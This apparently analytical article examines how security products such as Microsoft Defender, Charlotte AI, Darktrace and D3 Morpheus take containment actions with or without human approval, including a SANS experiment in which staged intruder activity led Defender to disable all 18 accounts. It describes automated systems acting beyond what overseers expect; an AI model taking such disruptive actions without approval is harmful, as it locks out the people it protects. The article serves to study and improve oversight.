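Vijilan, another managed security company, requires separate written authorization from an executive before it activates autonomous response for a client, according to *Governing Autonomous Response*, an undated lesson from its training academy. The lesson describes autonomous response as "never on by default" because software that acts by itself will sometimes act on a false alarm, and somebody accountable for the business should accept this risk.

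The lesson recommends starting with software that proposes actions for people to carry out, and measuring the quality of those proposals. A team can then automate the narrowest reversible actions, such as isolating a computer or suspending a session. Actions on domain controllers, critical production systems and executives' accounts should still require human approval, whatever the software's confidence level. For each automatic action, the software should record what it detected, why the detection passed the threshold and how to reverse the action.

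Requiring a signature first protects the client from unexpected actions better than Blackpoint's model does, but leaves it exposed for longer at the start. If the client's executive never signs, there is no automatic response to an attack at 3 a.m. A signed authorization can also become outdated. If it says only "autonomous response", it might cover actions that the provider adds years later, so the client should make sure it lists the permitted actions and systems.

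#### Four modes for different alerts

D3 Security's Morpheus platform lets a security team choose how much to automate for each class of alert. The company's *What Are Autonomy Modes?*, last updated in July 2026, describes four modes.

| Mode | What the platform does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Follows fixed rules, without AI judgment | Control of every rule and action |
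| AI-Assisted | Investigates and recommends a response | Approving each response action |
| AI-Led | Carries out lower-risk actions | Approving consequential and high-risk actions |
| Autonomous | Investigates and responds within preset limits | Setting the limits, overriding decisions and reviewing the log |

In Deterministic mode, a fixed rule can disable an account without approval, so moving an alert class from Deterministic to AI-Assisted could increase both the use of AI and the number of approvals. The modes therefore don't form a simple scale from requiring approval to acting without it.

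The customer also tags individual commands by risk, and these tags determine where the platform stops for approval. A company could let Morpheus handle reported spam by itself but require a person's approval before it disables an account. In Autonomous mode, Morpheus also adjusts its confidence based on past decisions, although D3 says it never acts on what it has learned without approval. The starting mode for new customers is undocumented.

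#### Falcon Complete

In CrowdStrike's managed service, Falcon Complete, the company's own analysts handle alerts for the customer. In April 2025 CrowdStrike said that these analysts use Charlotte AI to triage alerts and speed up their analysis, under expert human oversight. A person at CrowdStrike may therefore decide to isolate a customer's laptop while nobody at the customer's company is awake.

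CrowdStrike says Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default. A Falcon Complete customer also needs to know which actions CrowdStrike's staff may take without calling the customer first, and whether staff may hand any of those actions to an automatic workflow. These terms are not established, and a buyer should ask to see them in the contract.

Permissions limit managed services too. Blackpoint's agent can suspend a client's Microsoft 365 accounts only if the service has the right to do so in that client's system. Withdrawing that right would stop the suspensions regardless of the contract or the provider's settings, but the client would lose the protection. Such access also creates a risk even when the service works as intended. Lagonsin reports that attackers increasingly target managed service providers because a single breach can give them access to dozens or even hundreds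 of clients.

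## When automatic containment hits the wrong target

In May 2026 the SANS Institute, a security training organization, published a student paper, *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), on how an intruder could get Microsoft Defender to lock a company out of its own network. The intruder stages activity suspicious enough to pass Defender's confidence threshold, and automatic containment then cuts off the company's staff.

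### All 18 accounts

A CSO Online article of May 27, 2026, reposted on longform.social, describes the experiment. Enriquez built a small hybrid network with 18 user identities. A hybrid network combines a company's own servers with cloud services. He then simulated an intruder working by hand through several of the identities until Defender's confidence passed the threshold. Attack disruption disabled all 18 Active Directory accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and the domain became inaccessible.

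The experiment ended in disabled accounts, and Defender has been able to disable accounts automatically since 2022. The article presents the paper as a warning about automatic device isolation, which Microsoft was previewing at the time, but avoiding that preview would not protect a customer from having accounts disabled.

The small number of accounts limits what the experiment can show. At a company with 5,000 employees, an intruder would have to make thousands of accounts look compromised to get the same result, and Defender might not disable that many. The outcome also depends on configuration details that the article omits, such as whether Enriquez had excluded any accounts and what permissions Defender had. Still, the experiment shows that Defender can disable the last working administrator in at least one configuration.

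The severity of the weakness also depends on how many accounts the simulated intruder actually controlled. If it controlled all 18, disabling them was arguably the right response, and an attacker with the domain administrator's password could have done worse than lock everyone out. If it controlled only a few and made the rest look compromised, the weakness is far more serious, because an attacker would need only a few accounts to shut down a company. The article describes activity "across multiple identities", which fits either case.

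Locking out only the administrators may be enough for an attacker. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, told CSO that attackers can use such features, if left unconfigured, to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. Suppose the intruder in the payroll clerk's account got the two on-call administrators locked out at 3 a.m. The intruder could then carry on through another account while the administrators tried to get back in.

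Enriquez blames the way these systems decide. They compare the evidence with a threshold but, by his account, don't consistently consider how their actions will affect the whole organization. Eighteen decisions that each look reasonable can then add up to a result no administrator would have chosen.

### When analysts mistook the defense for the attack

The paper also reports a real incident from spring 2025 in which Defender caused an emergency by responding to a genuine threat. A phishing message led a user to enter a password on a malicious website. Defender detected this and within minutes disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on multiple managed devices.

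The security analysts did not realize Defender was imposing the restrictions. They thought an intruder was moving through the network or had already compromised much of it, and they called in security leadership. The restrictions were traced to Defender only after further investigation.

When Defender contains a user, the effect can look like a spreading attack. All enrolled computers start blocking the account, so problems appear on many machines at about the same time. The first people to notice may be help desk staff who never open the Defender portal.

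Defender marks its own actions with a banner and a tag on the incident page. Microsoft says it also adds "(attack disruption)" to the titles of incidents that other tools retrieve through its API. A November 2024 copy of the documentation already included ready-made searches for contained devices and users, so the analysts could probably have found the answer in the logs if they had suspected Defender. Microsoft's description suggests that the search for disabled accounts also returns accounts that staff disabled by hand, so it may not show whether Defender was responsible.

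Enriquez counts the incident as evidence that automatic containment works, because it interrupted the threat quickly. At QNET, Defender isolated a computer in about two minutes, and the analyst knew that the attack was already contained. Staff are more likely to know this if the company subscribes its on-call staff to Defender's notifications and shows the help desk what an automatic containment looks like.

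### Would Microsoft's controls have helped?

A Microsoft spokesperson told CSO that the company had no comment on the paper, but that its general guidance is for customers to keep attack disruption on because opting out "materially increases risk". The spokesperson said this is especially true for multistage attacks across several systems, such as human-operated attacks, business email fraud and the interception of login sessions, in which even a few extra minutes can hurt the business.

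Microsoft also accepted that security teams need control over autonomous actions. Administrators can set automation levels by device group and exclude selected users, devices or IP address ranges. Microsoft recommends these targeted settings over opting out entirely, and says customers can see all actions taken and reverse them at any time.

The experiment is a good test of these controls.

| Control | Would it have kept the 18 accounts working? | In place by default? |
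|---|---|---|
| Automation levels for device groups | Probably not, since they govern devices and Defender disabled accounts | Yes, but the default levels allow attack disruption to act |
| Excluding users | Yes, for each account on the list | No, an administrator has to add them |
| Excluding devices or IP ranges | Probably not | No, an administrator has to add them |
| Reversing the action | No, but it could have restored them afterwards | Yes, but a person has to use it |

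In *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, an undated reply on Microsoft's forum, Dylan warns that lowering the automation level may mean staff have to approve even the removal of everyday malware. For a company worried about account lockouts, that would be extra work with little protection against them.

Of the controls Microsoft's spokesperson suggested in the reply, only selectively excluding users would have prevented the lockout. Microsoft's documentation, however, says that excluding assets "isn't recommended". The two positions are consistent only if the list of exclusions stays short. Attackers would also want to steal an excluded administrator account, because Defender won't disable it automatically. A company could exclude one emergency account, keep its password offline, and set an alarm for every login.

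That account would also help reverse the action. In the forum thread, Dylan offers Defender's undo button as reassurance, which is reasonable when one clerk's account is wrongly disabled. After a lockout like the one in the experiment, however, someone still has to be able to sign in to use it. Because attack disruption also disables an account's copy in Entra ID, an administrator whose only Entra ID account is such a copy may be locked out of the Defender portal too. A cloud-only account still works if Active Directory fails, but Defender can also disable cloud accounts, so the emergency account needs an exclusion wherever it is.

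Microsoft's reply leaves out permissions, which could have set a firmer limit. With the older version of the sensor, Microsoft allows Defender for Identity to act through an account that has no right to disable administrators. If it had been set up that way, the domain administrator would have stayed enabled in Active Directory, however convincing the staged attack was.

#### A limit on how much can be shut off at once

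Enriquez recommends "privilege-aware safeguards" and "system-level constraints". Microsoft already uses system-level limits in other products. Automatic email deletion stops for approval if it would affect more than 10,000 messages, and the rollout of a new access policy pauses if it blocks more than 10% of sign-ins. Microsoft's overview of attack disruption mentions no such limit.

If Defender had needed approval to disable more than 10% of a company's accounts, it would have stopped at the second account in the experiment. At a company with 2,000 accounts, it could still have disabled up to 200 without asking, far more than it acted on in the ransomware attack on the educational institution. But an attacker who controlled hundreds of accounts could keep using some of them until a person responded. A separate rule could protect the last working administrator account, but an attacker who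 had stolen that account could then keep using it.

### What a 1% error rate would mean

Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) credits Defender's 68,000 disruptions a month with protecting 580,000 devices from encryption, but gives the confidence level only as "over 99%". An error rate of 1% would mean about 680 mistakes a month, and a rate of 0.1% would mean about 68.

| Share of disruptions that are correct | Mistaken disruptions a month |
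|---|---|
| 99% | 680 |
| 99.5% | 340 |
| 99.9% | 68 |
| 99.99% | About 7 |

This calculation assumes the confidence level applies to whole disruptions, although Microsoft defines it as the precision of its detectors. A disruption that draws on several detectors could be more reliable than any one of them. The calculation also assumes the 68,000 include the mistakes. If Microsoft counts only real attacks, there would be about 687 additional mistakes, which is nearly the same result.

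The more doubtful assumption is that Microsoft classifies the cases correctly. Microsoft decides whether a detection was right by combining its models' output, related signals from other products, and its experts' judgment. If a customer lifts a wrongful containment without reporting it, Microsoft could still count the case as a success.

A precision figure also leaves out the damage containment does during a real attack. The phishing in the spring of 2025 was real, so Defender's response to it would count as correct despite the false emergency. A lockout like the one in the experiment could also count as correct if an intruder deliberately provoked it, because the intruder would be real.

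The number of mistakes can grow even if accuracy doesn't change. In an earlier post, Microsoft reported 35,000 disrupted incidents a month, which would mean 350 mistakes a month at the same 1% error rate. At that rate, a company with one disruption a year would average one mistake a century, while a service provider looking after 500 such companies would see about five a year.

#### A mistake can cost minutes or days

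The harm depends on what Defender contains and for how long. Isolating an unused laptop for 20 minutes in the middle of the night does almost no harm, but disabling an account usually does more. Huntress, a security company whose managed service can also disable accounts, explains in *Closing the Gap* that disabling an account copied from Active Directory cuts its owner off from email, desktops and cloud apps. Huntress does this deliberately, to shut the attacker out of everything.

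If each of the 680 mistakes kept one person from working for two hours, the loss would be 1,360 working hours a month across all customers. If each kept one person from working for a 40-hour week, it would be 27,200. Microsoft ends isolation automatically to prevent prolonged harm to the business. But disabling an account, which usually cuts a person off from more than any other action, can also last the longest because it has no documented expiry.

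Neither total accounts for employees whose work others depend on. A single mistake that locks out the payroll clerk the day before payday could delay everyone's wages.

#### Why public cases give no error rate

At least one customer has reported unwanted automatic containment in another vendor's product. A post by saul-russell describes Cisco alarms that quarantined production devices. A setup mistake may have caused this, but the post suggests that the problem is not specific to Microsoft or to newer AI tools.

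Dylan, however, had heard no "horror stories" about attack disruption. One person's experience is weak evidence about a rare event, and at 99% precision most customers would never see a mistake. Published cases are no better a guide to the error rate, because vendors prefer to publish successes and customers have little reason to announce that they locked out their own staff. Comparing vendors would require each to report how many containments customers reversed and how long those containments had lasted.

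### What waiting costs

Even a product that makes mistakes can do less harm than a slow response. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the extra damage if the software waits for a person, and *W* the damage from a wrongful containment. Acting immediately is better on average if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

At 99% confidence, waiting is the better choice only if a wrongful containment would do more than 99 times as much damage as the delay. At 90%, the threshold falls to nine times. The case for acting immediately at 99% is therefore strong for an ordinary laptop, provided that the delay would do some real damage.

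The damage depends largely on the attacker's speed. The table compares published figures with a case in which a person approves an action ten minutes after the attack begins. The 2023 figures and the automated test come from SANS, and the encryption speed comes from Microsoft. The data theft figure comes from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, as reported by the security podcast Dark Perimeter. CrowdStrike published the 29-minute average in September 2026.

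| Stage of the attack | Time | Is approval after ten minutes soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| From the first compromise to another machine, average in 2023 | 79 minutes | Usually |
| The same, fastest case in 2023 | About 7 minutes | No |
| The same, average in 2026 | 29 minutes | Often |
| From first access to data theft, fastest cases in Unit 42's 2026 report | 72 minutes | Yes |
| Encrypting thousands of devices | Under 5 minutes | No |
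| Gaining full privileges in an automated test | About 60 seconds | No |

These times are not directly comparable, because they cover different parts of an attack. The table also overstates the time a human approver has, since software often detects an attack some time after it begins. If the first alert came 25 minutes after the compromise, an average attacker in 2026 would reach another machine four minutes later.

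SANS estimates that AI carries out privilege escalation and lateral movement about 47 times as fast as human attackers. It puts the human time at 60 to 79 minutes, which would make the AI time roughly 77 to 101 seconds. But the estimate compares research systems and an automated testing product with real criminals, who have to work in networks they don't know and may slow down to avoid detection. In a real attack described by SANS, an AI agent issued about 20,000 commands and took four days to get from its first reconnaissance to a full attack. People therefore had days to notice the attack, even if each step was too fast for a person to approve a response.

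They don't always use that time. The financial institution that ran Darktrace in human confirmation mode lost more than 300 GB over several weeks while proposed actions apparently went unread. At a company like that, waiting for a person can mean nobody acts, which makes *D* much larger than a ten-minute delay would suggest.

Even fast containment can come too late. In a domain compromise described by Microsoft, a stolen account's first malicious action exposed the credentials of the entire Active Directory to the attacker. Microsoft writes that stopping the account after that could not have prevented the compromise. When the attacker later used a different tool, attack disruption revoked an administrator account's sessions, which may have limited the later damage.

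The inequality also does not account for an attacker's ability to influence *p*. Someone who wants a company locked out will try to make the attack look as certain as possible, as Enriquez did. A high confidence score therefore does not justify disabling every account, because *W* grows with each additional one, and disabling the last administrator can do more harm than disabling all the others combined. Products could require approval at that point and still respond just as quickly to a single stolen account.

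Automatic containment is harder to get right on power grids and other control networks, because both delay and mistakes can be dangerous. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper, argues that these networks need automated containment to stay available during an attack, but that even seconds of disruption can cause outages and safety hazards. An operator could let the software isolate office laptops by itself without giving it access to the machines that control the grid.

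## Advertised autonomy and the settings customers use

When vendors launch a product that can respond to attacks, they usually advertise what it can do with every permission granted, but their documentation describes more cautious default settings. Attack disruption in Microsoft Defender is the exception. It acts by default, and some customers learn this only when it disables an account. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a minority of security operations centers let AI respond without approval, but the answers are reliable only if respondents know how their software is configured.

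### Launch claims and documentation

#### CrowdStrike

In April 2025 CrowdStrike described its Falcon platform as "taking action with bounded autonomy". George Kurtz, the company's founder and chief executive, said that Charlotte AI "responds autonomously within expert-defined guardrails". The customer's security team, not CrowdStrike, sets those guardrails. Until the team does so, Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions.

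On its current product page, CrowdStrike advertises that Charlotte AI "reasons, decides, and acts at machine speed". The default appears much further down, among the answers to common questions. The slogan is accurate once a customer has built a workflow that acts without approval, such as one that isolates a laptop. The advertised 90% reduction in incident response time also describes the product after that setup and comes from a customer's own assessment, so a team that has automated nothing shouldn't expect a similar result.

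In its 2025 press release on Detection Triage, CrowdStrike said Charlotte AI closes low-risk alerts. It now writes on the product page that security teams use their own criteria and playbooks to decide whether to escalate, close or route detections. If a customer hasn't set up a playbook, Charlotte AI therefore probably gives a verdict and leaves the alert open.

#### Palo Alto Networks

An article promoting Palo Alto Networks, reposted on longform.social, claims that revoking a stolen credential or isolating an affected system "no longer depends on an analyst's being available at the right moment". By default, both still depend on an analyst when XSIAM's agents do them, because they are sensitive actions that need approval. The claim becomes true if the customer removes that requirement or uses a playbook to contain threats without approval.

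#### Microsoft Perception

Microsoft sells Perception as "AI that acts" and contrasts it with Security Copilot, "AI that assists". On Perception's page, Microsoft first claims that green agents "remediate and harden", but later states that they "recommend actions", which fits the slogan less well. A buyer who reads only the slogan might expect Perception to change firewall rules by itself.

At the July 2026 launch, Microsoft officials said that Perception's agents would respond through "actuators". Foley (2026), writing for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft in *Microsoft's Latest Security Play*, noted that the officials did not specify how these would work. By November, Microsoft had added that an agent can use them to contain threats or strengthen defenses. This confirms that Perception has some means of acting, but customers still can't tell from it which actions run without approval.

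Microsoft's advice to customers is more careful than the slogan. It suggests starting with low-risk uses and expanding automation "as confidence grows".

Forrester, another analyst firm, noted at the launch that Microsoft's first demonstrations covered only hardening web applications. It wrote that many recent AI features "talk a big game" but have limits that customers discover only in live use, such as missing business context or high cost. Cost could also lead Perception's customers to limit its autonomy, because Microsoft charges by consumption and they would pay for any work an agent starts on its own.

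Forrester warned that agents may take a different path each time and that one agent's failure can spread to others. It recommended giving each agent its own narrow permissions and preventing irreversible actions. Users had given Forrester positive feedback on Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, but the firm considered Perception much more complex. That feedback is also weak evidence about agents that might reconfigure a network, because the Phishing Triage Agent closes alerts.

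#### Darktrace

Darktrace advertises that its software contains attacks "without waiting for a human". The default mode is undocumented, but many customers start by requiring approval. An IT Brief New Zealand article that otherwise praises the technology concedes that letting an AI act on a live network may sound "daunting" to some. According to a customer story on Darktrace's website, the motoring club AAA Washington wanted to see which actions the software would recommend, and how accurate and severe they were, before allowing any.

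"Without waiting for a human" describes a later stage that a customer like this may never reach. Darktrace's advertisement would be more useful if it included the number of customers that reach that stage.

### A disabled account and a puzzled administrator

When Microsoft launched user containment for attack disruption in October 2023, its vice president Rob Lefferts publicly called the feature an "on-by-default capability", Help Net Security reported. A customer was still surprised by the default fifteen months later.

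redherring (2025), in *AIR (Automated Investigation and Response) disables user in Active Directory*, described the incident on Microsoft's forum in January 2025. An attacker had intercepted a user's login session, probably after a phishing message and a shared OneDrive file. Defender detected the attack, disabled the account in Active Directory and suspended it in Entra ID. The administrator called this "new-to-us behavior" and asked whether Microsoft had added a feature.

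The user redherring attributed the action to automated investigation and response. Another user replied that it sounded like attack disruption, which they believed had been generally available since 2023, and explained how to undo the action. An administrator who confuses the two might set the automation level to Semi, which would not stop attack disruption.

According to redherring, Defender correctly identified the attack, and the surprise did no obvious harm, unlike in the spring 2025 incident, when analysts mistook Defender's restrictions for an intruder's work. Two cases are too few to show how common the misunderstanding is. But it is easy to explain, because the feature comes with the license, runs without anyone choosing to turn it on, and may do nothing visible until the first serious attack.

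This also complicates any survey of autonomy. If someone had asked redherring's team in December 2024 whether AI could act alone in its SOC, the team might have said no in good faith.

### How many SOCs let AI act

Many published figures on AI in security operations centers (SOCs) don't measure whether the AI has permission to act. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Ross Kelly, ITPro, November 2026) reports on a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI tools to SOCs. In that survey, 39% of respondents used AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. An autonomous investigation can end once the AI has collected evidence and reached a finding, so the second figure doesn't show how many companies let AI isolate a computer. The sample size is not established.

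The SANS Institute's annual SOC survey has a better-documented sample but a broader question. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations. Asked "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?", 36% said yes, and another 43% said they used such tools outside any defined workflow. The second group would include an analyst who pastes a suspicious command into a chatbot. AI used this informally is unlikely to have standing approval to disable accounts.

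Four other surveys come closer to the question of approval:

- Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) has the largest sample. The research company AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries for Darktrace in October and November 2025. All worked at organizations with at least 500 employees.
- Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, published results from 250 security leaders and practitioners. He works for Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst.
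- Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, had 536 respondents, all from organizations that were using AI or planning to. Backslash, a security vendor, sponsored the survey, and Bromiley also works for Prophet Security.
- Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, asked about automated response in general, with or without AI. His breakdown by industry implies about 300 respondents. Rapid7, another vendor, distributes the report.

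| Survey | What it measured | Most autonomous answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" | 14%: AI can act independently, including some remediation | 70%: AI can act with human approval; 13%: AI only recommends; 2%: AI plays no role in decisions |
| Kohgadai | How much AI may do | 30%: AI runs low-risk actions automatically; 13%: medium-risk ones too | 44%: AI recommends and a person executes; 13%: AI only reads and triages |
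| Bromiley | "How would you characterize your AI deployment maturity?" | 7%: fully autonomous, with very little oversight | 93%: four other stages, from pilot to mission-critical |
| Lemon | "Have you integrated automated response mechanisms in your operations?" | 13%: fully; 66%: partially | 15%: not at all |

#### Why the figures differ

Kohgadai's 43% may be compatible with Darktrace's 14%. Only 40% of Kohgadai's respondents run AI in their SOC, and the question about autonomy probably went only to them. If so, the 43% is about 17% of the whole sample. Kohgadai doesn't define a low-risk action. If adding a note to an alert counts, the share that allows automatic containment is lower still.

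Bromiley's 7% is a share of organizations that already use AI, equal to about 5% of all respondents. It probably misses some automatic containment, because "fully autonomous" was one option on a maturity scale. A team that lets software disable accounts every night could just as well have chosen "mature production", which meant that AI was part of daily operations.

Lemon's figures are higher because they include older automation. Among organizations that automate the step from detection to response, 76% use predefined playbooks and 36% use machine learning. A fixed rule that disables an account after a login from abroad counts as automated response in Lemon's figures, but a respondent to Darktrace's survey might not have thought of it as AI. A playbook can also pause for an analyst's approval, so an automated response does not necessarily run without it.

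The trend in Lemon's survey does not match the advertising. The share of respondents with fully automated response fell from 16% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, which Lemon attributes to continuing caution about false positives and business impact. With samples of this size, a three-point drop could easily be chance. Response at "machine speed" is evidently not yet usual. Only 3% of respondents said their organization typically responds to a confirmed threat within seconds, while 40% said minutes and 38% said hours.

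In September, Woollacott (2026) similarly reported in *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* that security teams spend most of their time sorting alerts and gathering data by hand.

#### Who gave the answers

In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said that AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their tools are and that practitioners are more realistic. If so, the 14% figure for all respondents is probably too high, because most of them held leadership roles.

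Analysts could also be wrong. Those who have never seen attack disruption act may not know it is on, as redherring's post illustrates. An executive who approved the purchase or signed a contract with a managed provider could know about automatic actions that night-shift analysts don't. Only a comparison with the actual settings could show which group was more accurate.

The options also overlap. A company might have Defender with attack disruption on, which acts without approval, and an agent in XSIAM that needs approval to isolate a laptop, but the respondent has to choose one level for the whole SOC. "With human approval" is ambiguous as well, since it could mean that a person accepts each action or that an administrator approved a whole class of actions in advance.

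In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of teams said a person has to review every verdict before the alert is closed. That rule is stricter than the one Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent follows, since the agent closes alerts without such a review.

### Plans and attitudes

Other often-quoted figures describe what organizations intend or feel. A survey by the security vendor Gurucul and Cybersecurity Insiders found that 87% of more than 700 security leaders were deploying, piloting or evaluating AI-powered SOC tools. According to BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools*, only 31% used them across their core detection and response workflows. Neither figure shows whether the tools take actions or only recommend them.

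*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reported that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. The survey covered IT operations in general. Some hesitant companies may already have automated some actions, so the share that lets AI act without approval could be higher than 23%.

Bromiley asked practitioners in which areas they were confident in AI decisions made without human interaction. For incident response, 37% were confident, but only 30% were for confirming that a threat is real, a judgment that automated containment relies on. These answers don't show which settings teams use, but the gap between 37% and the 7% who call their deployment fully autonomous suggests that some teams would allow more autonomy than they do now.

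In Darktrace's survey, 74% of respondents said they were limiting what AI may do in their SOC until it explains its output better. Yet 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind that output. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63% agreed with both statements. They may want more detailed explanations before they allow an action than before they accept a summary. Or they may worry more about locking out the wrong person, but cite explainability because it is an acceptable answer in a survey.

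### The usage figures vendors could publish

Data on customers' settings would avoid most of these problems, but none of the main vendors compared here seems to publish how many customers let its products act without approval. The figures they do publish are counts of events. Microsoft's figure of 68,000 disrupted attacks a month shows that attack disruption runs at many companies, as expected for a feature that is on by default, but it doesn't show how many customers have excluded accounts or device groups, or opted out.

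According to the longform.social article, Palo Alto Networks' Cortex platform performs 1.9 billion automated actions a year. That is about 60 a second across all customers, and most are probably small steps such as looking up an address or adding data to a case. A few large customers with busy playbooks could account for much of the total. The figure does not show how many actions isolated computers or disabled accounts, or how many of those a person had approved.

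Vendors could probably produce figures on the settings customers use. Darktrace's analysts name the response mode in several published cases, so the company can see at least some customers' settings. Microsoft has published the share of free-plan customers that keep its security defaults. A similar figure for attack disruption would show how often customers who know about the default accept it.

### How much autonomy to allow

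#### The case against waiting

Vendors argue that cautious customers give attackers time, and Darktrace has published a case to illustrate this. XorDDoS, malware used to recruit computers for attacks that flood websites with traffic, reached a customer's network in the early hours. The customer had set Darktrace's response to human confirmation mode, probably nobody was around to approve the proposed actions, and the infection succeeded.

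Darktrace writes that autonomous response "would have entirely prevented" the infection attempt. An immediate block would very likely have helped, since the attack happened when nobody could respond. The claim of complete prevention is harder to accept, because Darktrace's response was active at the healthcare organization that World Leaks attacked and the ransomware still ran. Letting the software act alone only at night would also have allowed an immediate block in this case.

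In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that AI should detect and remediate without waiting for approval at every step, and that people should oversee policies and critical systems instead of sorting alerts. Aubley is the chief executive of Sevii, which sells automatic remediation.

The product category he describes is less radical. Security teams set the rules by type of asset. The software repairs low-risk machines automatically, but a person reviews and approves the action before it isolates, restarts or patches a high-value system. For example, it might repair a payroll clerk's laptop on its own but need approval to restart the payroll server. A company that already exempts its servers from automatic isolation has much the same arrangement.

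Aubley also writes that defenders give attackers a 241-day head start on average. This figure supports better detection more than it supports removing approvals. If an intruder goes unnoticed for months, an analyst who takes 20 minutes to approve an isolation adds almost nothing to the delay. The approval time matters in fast attacks, such as ransomware that encrypts a network within minutes, but the 241-day average is weak evidence about those.

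#### Who pays for a mistake

Paul Nguyen, co-chief executive of the identity security company Permiso, gave a simpler explanation for customers' caution in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*. He said that anyone whose action cuts off the chief executive's email is "worried about getting fired".

His remark shows why the administrator who chooses the setting may be more cautious than is best for the company. If automatic containment locks out the chief executive, everyone knows who switched it on, but if an attack spreads while a proposed response waits overnight for approval, people are more likely to blame the attacker, the vendor or understaffing. The administrator therefore has good reason to require approval even when acting immediately would cause less harm on average.

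When a product acts without approval by default, nobody at the company has to sign off on that setting. That may be one reason attack disruption is so widespread and why some administrators don't know they have it. Executives could achieve the same effect more openly by approving a list of automatic actions.

#### The case for proof first

Koh (2026) argued in *Why security leaders are cautious about agentic AI* that agentic AI in security needs "outcomes, not hype". A survey of about 200 SOCs, conducted early in 2026 for the SOC-CMM maturity report, gives that position some support. Among respondents, 10% said AI had delivered excellent value and 19% said good value. Cybersensus emphasizes the remaining 71%, but that figure combines those who reported some value with those who reported none.

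Sixty-three percent of Bromiley's respondents reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past 12 months, and 42% said it had happened more than five times.

These answers justify checking AI's advice, but they don't show whether AI should contain attackers automatically. A team that asks an assistant 50 questions a day will get more bad answers than a team that asks one a week, even if both tools are equally accurate. Misleading guidance on a difficult investigation is also a different failure from a wrongful containment. Attack disruption acts only when its evidence passes a very high threshold, while a chatbot answers whatever an analyst asks.

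In a survey published by Rapid7, 92% of respondents said AI enhances human analysts rather than replacing them, but 41% worried about relying on it too much. One of Bromiley's respondents said their team treats AI as "a digital intern" and checks its work, partly to keep the skills they will need when the AI fails.

Many teams that ask for proof do not collect the data they would need. In Bromiley's survey, 45% tracked time and cost savings, but only 37% tracked precision, 25% recall and 17% the false-positive rate. Kohgadai found that 19% relied on vendors' accuracy figures and 5% had no formal way to validate AI verdicts.

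A team can gather much of the missing evidence by using human confirmation mode or an approval step in a workflow. Over three months, it could record each proposed action, whether the proposal was right, and how long the proposal waited for an answer. If analysts properly examined 200 proposals to isolate workstations and rejected none, the true error rate would probably be below about 1.5%. The team could then let the software isolate workstations without approval, but still require approval for actions on administrators' accounts, for which it might have seen only three proposals.
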